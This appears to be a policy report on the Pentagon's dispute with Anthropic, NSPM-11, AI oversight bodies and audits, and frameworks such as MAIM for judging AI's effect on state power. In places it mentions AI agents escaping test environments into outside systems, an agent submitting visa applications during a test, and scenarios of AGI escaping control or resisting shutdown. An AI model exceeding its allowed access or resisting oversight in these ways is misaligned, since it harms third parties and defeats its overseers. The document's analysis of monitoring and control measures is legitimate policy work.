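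At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence.

The paperwork followed. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. That morning Michael also sent Amodei another draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

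### What the rivals accepted

At the February meeting Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order applied to every AI contract, so the eight companies the Pentagon announced in May as suppliers for its classified networks presumably accepted "any lawful use". The Pentagon has mostly announced these deals without publishing the contracts, so outsiders can't easily check whether any include extra promises.

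OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement relied more on technical limits, mainly filters that OpenAI runs in the classified cloud. Amodei, who had just lost the business to OpenAI, called this "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that The Information published. Unlike Anthropic's list, a filter can stop a request that nobody at the company sees. How much it protects anyone depends on whether the Pentagon can insist that it allow every lawful request.

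### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco sided with the company on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the other statute. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. MeriTalk explained that, as a result, Anthropic couldn't supply the Pentagon but could work with other agencies, and contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

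The final rulings, on 27 August and 25 September, split the same way.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge thought so |
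| Why Hegseth acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Outcome | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stands |

The courts disagreed about intent because the laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reasoning rather than rejecting it. But the wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about Hegseth's reasons, since both cases rested on the same facts and record. Michael's memo supports either reading of those reasons, because he complained both that Anthropic's terms went beyond the law and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

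The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the department. It asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms.

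Both examples look weaker in Lin's order. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The remark about the operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier. Lin found nothing in the record showing whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object.

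The government also gave up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after installation. The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every developer trains its own models, so this reasoning could apply to any of them. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise says that agencies could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with operations.

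On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, filed a supporting brief calling the designation "a sham process". The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with how widely the reasoning could apply. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

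The FASCSA designation remains in force for now, but a contractor has to remove Claude from its Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, a CNBC interviewer said in a question to Michael the next day. So the financial harm does look "contained", at least for a company this large. A startup that lost every defence contractor as a customer might not survive long enough to win in court.

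### The argument for the Pentagon

Unlike a software company, an elected government decides how to fight, within the law, and answers to voters for it. Todd Blanche, now attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A commander who builds a plan around a model also needs to know that it will work when it is needed. Michael says that in a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Even if the company always said yes, the call could cause a delay while missiles were in the air.

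Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reason not to buy Claude for work that its terms forbid, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using it to check a ship's wiring diagrams. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Commanders already plan around the known limits of their equipment, and a ban known in advance is easier to plan around than a model that fails without warning. The phone call is a real problem, but the parties could solve it by agreeing on exceptions beforehand, or by letting the department act first and report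 afterwards.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, it would have lost little by agreeing in writing to give up those uses. But his statement rules out less than it seems to. A person who launches a drone and leaves it to find its own targets is still involved. The phone-location search might be legal, and Anthropic might still call it mass surveillance.

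Michael has since described broader limits than the court record does. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". He may have been referring to terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop. If the company still insisted on those bans, his point about weapons makers in the supply chain would be much stronger.

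### The argument for Anthropic

Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails than its customers do, and a maker that believes its product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to sell it for that use. The company also points out that requiring uses to be "lawful" is a weak limit where Congress hasn't updated the law to cover the technology. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers told the appeals court the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The former officials add, in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that developers will be less willing to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

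The government's use of Anthropic's models makes the claims of danger less convincing. It used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, and the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance need different defences. The main argument for the weapons limit is that the model is not reliable enough. The Pentagon can test that for itself, and the next model may be more reliable, so a contract could end the ban once independent tests show an error rate below an agreed figure. Tests cannot settle whether the surveillance limit is needed, because a model that tracks citizens accurately is more worrying than one that makes mistakes. By asking for that limit, Anthropic was trying to set a rule that a legislature would normally set. It had a fair claim to refuse to do the work itself, but one company's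 refusal does not protect citizens if the agency can use a rival's model instead.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Section 2(c) of Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

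Claude Gov seems to have met most of this test already, since Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down an installed copy. The test is harder to meet when a company hosts and operates the model, because it refers to "capability". A contract can forbid OpenAI from switching off its service, but OpenAI's engineers would still be able to. To remove that ability, an agency would have to run the model on its own machines or keep a spare copy there.

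The phrase "prevent use of" could cover more than an off switch. Training a model to refuse certain requests prevents some uses, and a contract that bans certain uses also prevents them in a sense. If agencies read the phrase that broadly, section 2(c) would also settle the argument about permitted uses.

On surveillance, section 2(d) bars only what is "unauthorized or unlawful", which leaves the phone-location search where it was.

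Section 3(b) makes the loss of contracts and subcontracts the penalty for companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. The memorandum doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a company would qualify by refusing the same clause in three negotiations or only by breaking three contracts.

Exceptions last at most one year and can cover urgent operations or testing. The head of the agency must personally report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The White House text doesn't specify whether an agency may renew an exception, so an office that needs two years to build a system around a model would risk losing its exception partway through.

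Breaking Defense read the memorandum as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic, with exceptions in the document that could allow the NSA to use Mythos. But parts of the agency soon lost access to the newer Mythos 5.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

Section 3(a) required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new version, and if one exists, its contents are unknown. The 2023 version doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that leave people an appropriate degree of judgement over the use of force.

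Any policy on autonomous weapons needs clearly defined terms. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the existing definitions. Without a shared definition, Anthropic and the Pentagon could have signed the same ban and still disagreed about whether a particular drone violated it.

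The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), Hegseth ordered officials on 30 September to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The secretary can also rewrite a directive, so a supplier that signs an "all lawful purposes" contract may be agreeing to future uses that the Pentagon's rules forbid today.

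### Who should draw the line

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum dealt with control of the system but left open who decides what the system may do. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz, he says that authority belongs with Congress. He wants lawmakers to write the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the defence and intelligence bills, and to fund independent evaluation.

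Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, worries more about the people applying the memorandum than about its text. He sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, and he supports making commanders responsible for how they use AI. But he thinks this works only if leaders respect checks on their power, and he doubts that this administration does. He too wants Congress to watch closely as it writes the defence authorisation bill.

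Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses outright and required extra care with others. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticises NSPM-11 for having no equivalent in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC also objects that the new memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the Constitution protects many non-citizens too. The same passage mentions constitutional protections in general, so an agency would be wrong to read it as covering only citizens, but the wording could easily have been clearer.

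EPIC's framework would be better than nothing, but the executive can undo its own bans. The Department of Homeland Security recently authorized its chief AI officer to make exceptions to its list of prohibited uses, as long as they are legal and the officer records the reasons (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Courts rule only on the disputes that reach them. The judges in the Anthropic cases had to decide whether Hegseth could exclude a supplier, and they could do that without deciding when a machine may choose whom to kill.

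That makes Nguyen's answer the most persuasive of these. A statute would bind every supplier and every agency, so a company wouldn't lose business to less scrupulous rivals, and a new defence secretary couldn't repeal it with a memo. But Congress moves slowly on AI, and it would have to define "mass surveillance" and the human role in an attack, which the two sides failed to do in three months of emails. The annual defence bill is the most practical place to start, since Congress passes one nearly every year, and the House has already used its current version to extend the cyber information-sharing act.

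## Using advisory councils, auditors and outside experts

Until Congress sets its own limits, people chosen by the companies or the administration do much of the checking. They have different jobs despite their similar titles. If an AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a hospital's records, a member of the developer's advisory council may hear about it at the next meeting and suggest a change. An auditor tests whether the developer's monitoring works. A government adviser may recommend a new rule to a department, and a coordinating body decides which agency deals with the company.

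| Role | Main example | Who appoints | Access to secrets | Power to compel | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a company | Anthropic's national security council | The company | Whatever the company chooses to show | None | None |
| Advising a government | The Homeland Security board of 2024; the planned expert reserve | A department or agency | Government secrets only with a clearance and a reason to see them | None | Varies; many federal committees must open their meetings and papers, with exceptions for secret work |
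| Auditing a company | Outside auditors under the White House Accord | The company | Whatever the contract allows | None, though an auditor can refuse to approve the controls | None in the Accord's four layers |
| Coordinating agencies | The Super Intelligence Force | The president | Broad, through its members | None of its own, but its members' agencies have plenty | None announced |

### Advising a company

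Anthropic (2025) announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August of that year, with 11 members from both parties:

- Roy Blunt and Jon Tester are former senators. Tester chaired the subcommittee that oversaw $800 billion of defence and intelligence spending.
- Patrick Shanahan was acting defence secretary in Trump's first term, David Cohen was deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber ran cybersecurity at the NSA.
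- Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby each ran the nuclear weapons agency NNSA, Gordon-Hagerty under Trump and Hruby under Biden.
- Christopher Fonzone was the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.
- Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken advised congressional leaders on national security.
- Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security.

Anthropic wants the council's members to help it find uses for its models in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and science, deepen its partnerships with government, and support industry standards. It did not give them the job of deciding which government work to refuse. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way of "locking in its place" in a rich market. The announcement gives some support to that reading because it also lists the company's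 government business, including the $200 million Pentagon contract and an offer of Claude to all three branches of government for $1.

If that was the aim, the council failed with the most important customer. Six months later Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even though its advisers included a former acting defence secretary. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any of the council's advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the members urged a compromise that Amodei rejected or agreed with him.

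Members of a board of directors have much more power than outside advisers, because they vote and can usually dismiss the chief executive. They also see far more information. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee that June. Keith Alexander, an earlier NSA director, joined Amazon's board in 2020. But directors' legal duties are to the organisation they direct, so one who learns of an embarrassing flaw isn't free to tell a former colleague at the agency.

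### Advising a government

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security turned to AI companies for advice by setting up an AI Safety and Security Board. Its 22 founding members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, alongside academics, civil rights leaders and public officials. In November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on who should be responsible for what when power companies, hospitals and other critical services use AI. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, which ended the board after nine months.

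The board at least left a document that people can read and criticise. One obvious criticism is that developers helped write guidance on their own responsibilities.

Section 5(b) of NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of individual experts from outside government whom agencies can call on when needed. It made the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) responsible, with help from Homeland Security, and gave it until 3 October 2026 to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve. Under that wording, OPM only has to start work by the deadline. It doesn't appear to have announced any members.

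The memorandum leaves hard questions about conflicts of interest and security clearances to OPM. An engineer who joins while working for Google might have to assess a flaw in an OpenAI model, and OPM would have to decide whether she may do that and what she may tell Google afterwards. If OPM waits for a crisis before vetting anyone for a clearance, the vetting will probably take longer than the crisis lasts. A reserve of cleared, unpaid academics would have fewer conflicts of interest, but many of them would have less recent experience with frontier models.

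### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run many other companies' models, did not. The document is two pages long, and Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models getting into systems they shouldn't.
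2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure the company acts on them.

OpenAI's Medicare incident shows what each layer could add. With good monitoring, OpenAI might have noticed the agent's connection to an Australian government system in June instead of August. The internal team could have found the gap earlier by staging a harmless escape and checking whether an alarm went off. The auditor would repeat that exercise without relying on the team's word, and the board committee could ask why the alarm had failed. But all four layers report within the company, and none would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

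Promises of outside checks are not new. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to security testing before release, carried out "in part by independent experts", according to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The Accord adds a route from the tester to the company's board, and since 3 December 2026 it has had dates. CNA carried the White House's account of that day's meeting between officials and all six companies:

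| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for the controls in place; held a first meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies agreed to hire auditors but will only "aim" to hold the committee meeting. The order of these steps is also awkward, because a company had 28 days to find an auditor, who could start work a month before there were minimum standards to audit against. An early auditor could help draft those standards, but it would then be auditing against standards it had helped write. Because each company sets its standards internally, the six auditors could approve quite different sets of controls.

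Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check the results. "We're not just going to sit around," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The audits would be considerably more useful if officials could check them, but the Accord doesn't give officials access. The FTC may still have some leverage because it can sue companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that announced an audit and never held one.

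### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for much longer than an auditor, who may visit only once a year, and could watch a training run as it happens. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators from outside organisations, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

Anthropic made its pledge alone, as the first of three steps that Amodei proposed for pacing AI development. OpenAI's pledge depends on Anthropic's, so OpenAI will have a demanding example to match if Anthropic gives evaluators access to training logs and lets them publish. But if Anthropic gives them only a desk and a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI can keep its word by offering the same. Anthropic could make the two companies' arrangements easy to compare by publishing its contract with the evaluators.

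Both companies could also use embedded evaluators to meet the Accord's third layer, which accepts an "auditor or evaluator". That seems reasonable as long as the evaluators can report to the board committee without going through the managers whose work they check. The evaluators should also be able to warn a government agency about an urgent danger. After a year of working alongside the researchers, an evaluator may become reluctant to write a harsh report, so the outside organisation should rotate its staff.

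### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Kupor. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth among the other members, and Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, take part from outside government. Trump also promised that the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

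The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and divided up the work, which CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* summarises:

- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response. He is to develop ways for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.
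- Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord.

The Force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the study covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The Force's report to Trump is due within 120 days, or by 12 February 2027 counting from the first meeting. The White House set up the Force for only 120 days, so unless Trump extends it, Clayton's working group will have 12 days after the Accord's January deadline to find out which companies complied.

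*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority, but its members are powerful. Hegseth can exclude a supplier from defence work, and Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Developers therefore have reason to take seriously the Force's leaders' warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that their first case involved an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during a test.

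The first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. Yet the charter, which the White House hasn't released, reportedly directs the Force to consider a legal duty for developers to report breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. The short life of the Homeland Security board supports her view. The administration doesn't seem to have built support in Congress either. Several influential Republican senators weren't told of the plans beforehand, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*, which retells a Deutsche Welle article.

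### Conflicts of interest

Several people in these roles have worked for both government and AI developers. Hruby ran the NNSA in 2024, when it was already testing Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and by August 2025 she was advising Anthropic. Joel Meyer, who set up Homeland Security's first AI task force, now runs Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies. CSET's *Advisory Board* page also lists him as an adviser to the Georgetown centre, which comments on government testing of AI. None of this is evidence that anyone acted improperly, but an official who hopes to work for a developer may treat it leniently, and a former official may persuade old colleagues to buy a product they would otherwise have compared more carefully with others.

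Anthropic has a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to hold the company to its public mission. Fontaine belongs to both the trust and the council, so he helps Anthropic win government work and also judges whether it keeps to its mission. Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined in January 2026 and gave up his seat later that year to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. He was right to leave the trust, but it would be better if trustees couldn't take jobs at the company for a few years after leaving, because the prospect of one could affect their judgement while they serve.

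The Force has conflicts of interest too. Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified its designation, is now designing the system through which Anthropic should report its own failures. Anthropic might well tell him as little as it can. Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead a risk study. Sacks is an investor and was reportedly one of the callers before Trump dropped the 90-day draft order.

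The usual reply is that hardly anyone else has the knowledge. This is largely true for nuclear weapons, since most people with the right clearances have worked for the government or its laboratories. In policy, a good example is Cuéllar, who co-led the study that informed California's law on frontier AI. Excluding people like him would leave companies with worse advice. The reply is much less convincing when an adviser mainly knows how the Pentagon buys things, because that knowledge helps the company sell but doesn't help anyone judge whether the model is safe.

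American law restricts former senior officials' lobbying of their old agencies for a period after they leave, but mostly leaves them free to advise a company in private. Companies could partly close that gap by publishing what their advisers earn and whether they hold shares. Advisers could also stay out of any discussion about selling to an agency they recently left. The rules should be stricter for auditors. Someone who earns, or hopes to earn, most of their income from one developer shouldn't certify its controls.

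### Questions to ask about a council

An impressive list of members reveals little about whether anyone listens to them. These questions are more useful, and a council with real influence should be able to answer most of them without giving away secrets:

- Who appoints the members, and can the same person dismiss them for an unwelcome opinion?
- Do they hear about a decision while it can still change? Anthropic's council would have mattered most in December 2025, when Amodei and Michael were exchanging drafts.
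- What can they see for themselves? A member who reads only management's slides can't notice what management left out.
- Can anyone name a product, contract or release date that changed because of their advice?
- Have they ever disagreed with the company or the department in public, or resigned and explained why?
- Are they paid, and do they own shares? Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention pay, and after the company's stock market listing even a small grant of shares could be worth a great deal.
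- If the company or the department rejects their advice, does it have to give them a written reason?

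## Judging how frontier AI shifts the balance between states

Officials who decide how tightly to guard a model, or whether an ally may use it, need to estimate how it would help a rival state. They usually start from test scores because those are the numbers they have. Drawing conclusions about national power from those scores takes several more steps, and the later steps have less evidence behind them.

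### From a test score to national power

Suppose a foreign model completes a simulated attack on a company network. An analyst who concludes that the model's home government could now win a war by blacking out its rival's cities is making five claims at once.

| Step | What the analyst is claiming | Where the claim is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can carry out such attacks | The test network had no defenders, and a power grid runs on different equipment |
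| Access | The foreign armed forces have the model and enough chips to run it | The company may be short of chips, or the armed forces may have a better model that no outsider has tested |
| Adoption | Their hackers use it in their daily work | Having an account isn't the same as using it |
| Countermeasures | The rival's defences won't stop it | Defenders can use AI too, and may fix the flaws first |
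| Effect | The blackout would decide the war | Power may return within hours, and the victim may retaliate |

If an analyst's conclusion combines five claims, and she is 80 per cent sure of each one assuming the earlier ones are true, she should be only about 33 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.8⁵).

Assessments of the balance between states can easily overlook adoption. GenAI.mil users sent so few prompts on average that a Chinese analyst who counted accounts would have greatly overestimated how much the Pentagon was benefiting from AI. Countermeasures can even reverse an assessment, since a model that finds software flaws may help the defender more than the attacker if the defender installs fixes quickly.

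### RAND's five problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND wrote a paper on the problems it would create for national security. A month later, Mitre presented these problems to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans.

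One problem is the "wonder weapon", a capability that gives a sudden advantage to whoever develops it first. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back in kind. Tests against well-defended networks would help show whether such an attack is possible, as would a count of the separate systems an attacker would have to disable at once. Mythos's success on an undefended range is little evidence on either point.

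AGI might also change the sources of military strength more gradually. It could favour the side that hides over the side that searches, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. Mitre thinks the history of military innovation shows that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. OpenAI, which sells a general-purpose technology, likewise argues that such technologies and economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons. The best evidence would come from military units, for example how much faster they plan an operation or repair equipment after using a model for a year.

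Another risk is the "malicious mentor", a model that guides an amateur through making a dangerous weapon. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon isn't the same as building it, so chemistry questions like DualChem's are a limited test of this risk. A better test would give one group of novices a model and another group ordinary internet access, then compare how they do at harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills.

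An AGI might also escape human control and act on its own. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents can leave a test environment and do harm, but it is weaker evidence that a model would resist being switched off, the extreme case Mitre describes.

The last problem is instability, because a race for AGI could lead to war even if nobody is close to building it. Governments act on what they think their rivals can do, so evidence about leaders' beliefs matters more here than any benchmark. Mazarr finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect gradual competition and don't see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching.

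In a talk, Mitre stressed that easing one of these problems can make another worse, according to the research company NSI. For instance, a government that hurries to build the wonder weapon first gives its rival a reason to hurry too. He told the Senate committee that agencies should experiment with the technology themselves and plan for surprises, such as China getting ahead.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

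The best-known proposal for preventing such a war is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tries to become the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter states from trying.

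The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, possibly including defences that make nuclear retaliation useless.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use that power. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system.
3. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people and a small lead quickly becomes a huge one.
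4. Rivals can sabotage such a project today. The data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
5. States will therefore threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so they should agree on how to do it without starting a war.

A state would begin with spying, then secretly sabotage training runs, and physically damage data centres only if milder steps failed. To keep this stable, the proposal recommends that rivals discuss in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres away from cities, and eventually let each other verify what the data centres are doing.

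#### Could rivals see each other's progress?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can track chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because it needed much less hardware than they expected. American officials might attack because China is stockpiling chips that are really for a national cloud service, or do nothing because they missed a breakthrough, and either mistake could be disastrous. Spying could also cause trouble, since an agent who can see a laboratory's progress may be able to steal its methods.

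*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a similar assumption, that states can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also expect inspections to help states detect such progress.

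Those inspections don't exist yet, and they would have to check something hard to see. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI helps people, and a company could cross that line without buying any new chips.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That's a fair point, but cutting off a country's electricity is obviously hostile, whereas training a better model is routine work for AI companies.

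#### Would sabotage work?

Mazarr, who works at RAND, doesn't find the threat credible, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could do plenty of damage without hitting them all, for example by blocking the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues raised the even more basic objection that a state that gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that carries on and gets sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend money on protection and might steer it towards safer methods. This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival down, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter one, which was their original claim.

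#### Would it start a war?

The RAND critics fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side examines the other's research for a reason to attack. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War by relying on a first strike. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emptive and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say the danger of war comes from the race, and that agreed steps would make panic less likely. They may be right about the race, but the steps would reduce panic only if both governments settled them beforehand and believed each other. Governments that could do that might be able to agree on limits to the research instead.

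The proposal also conflicts with current American policy. It discourages states from protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival would see the protection as a drastic escalation, while NSPM-11 tells agencies to help companies secure their models and data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains the worry that if projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. But a laboratory that foreign saboteurs can get into is also vulnerable to theft, which is the more immediate problem, so the companies should probably accept the agencies' help.

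#### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. He also wants the United States to watch foreign progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the country to be able to withstand the arrival of AGI, whoever gets it first. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, sees resilience as a competitive advantage too, since a country that recovers quickly from AI accidents may overtake one with better models.

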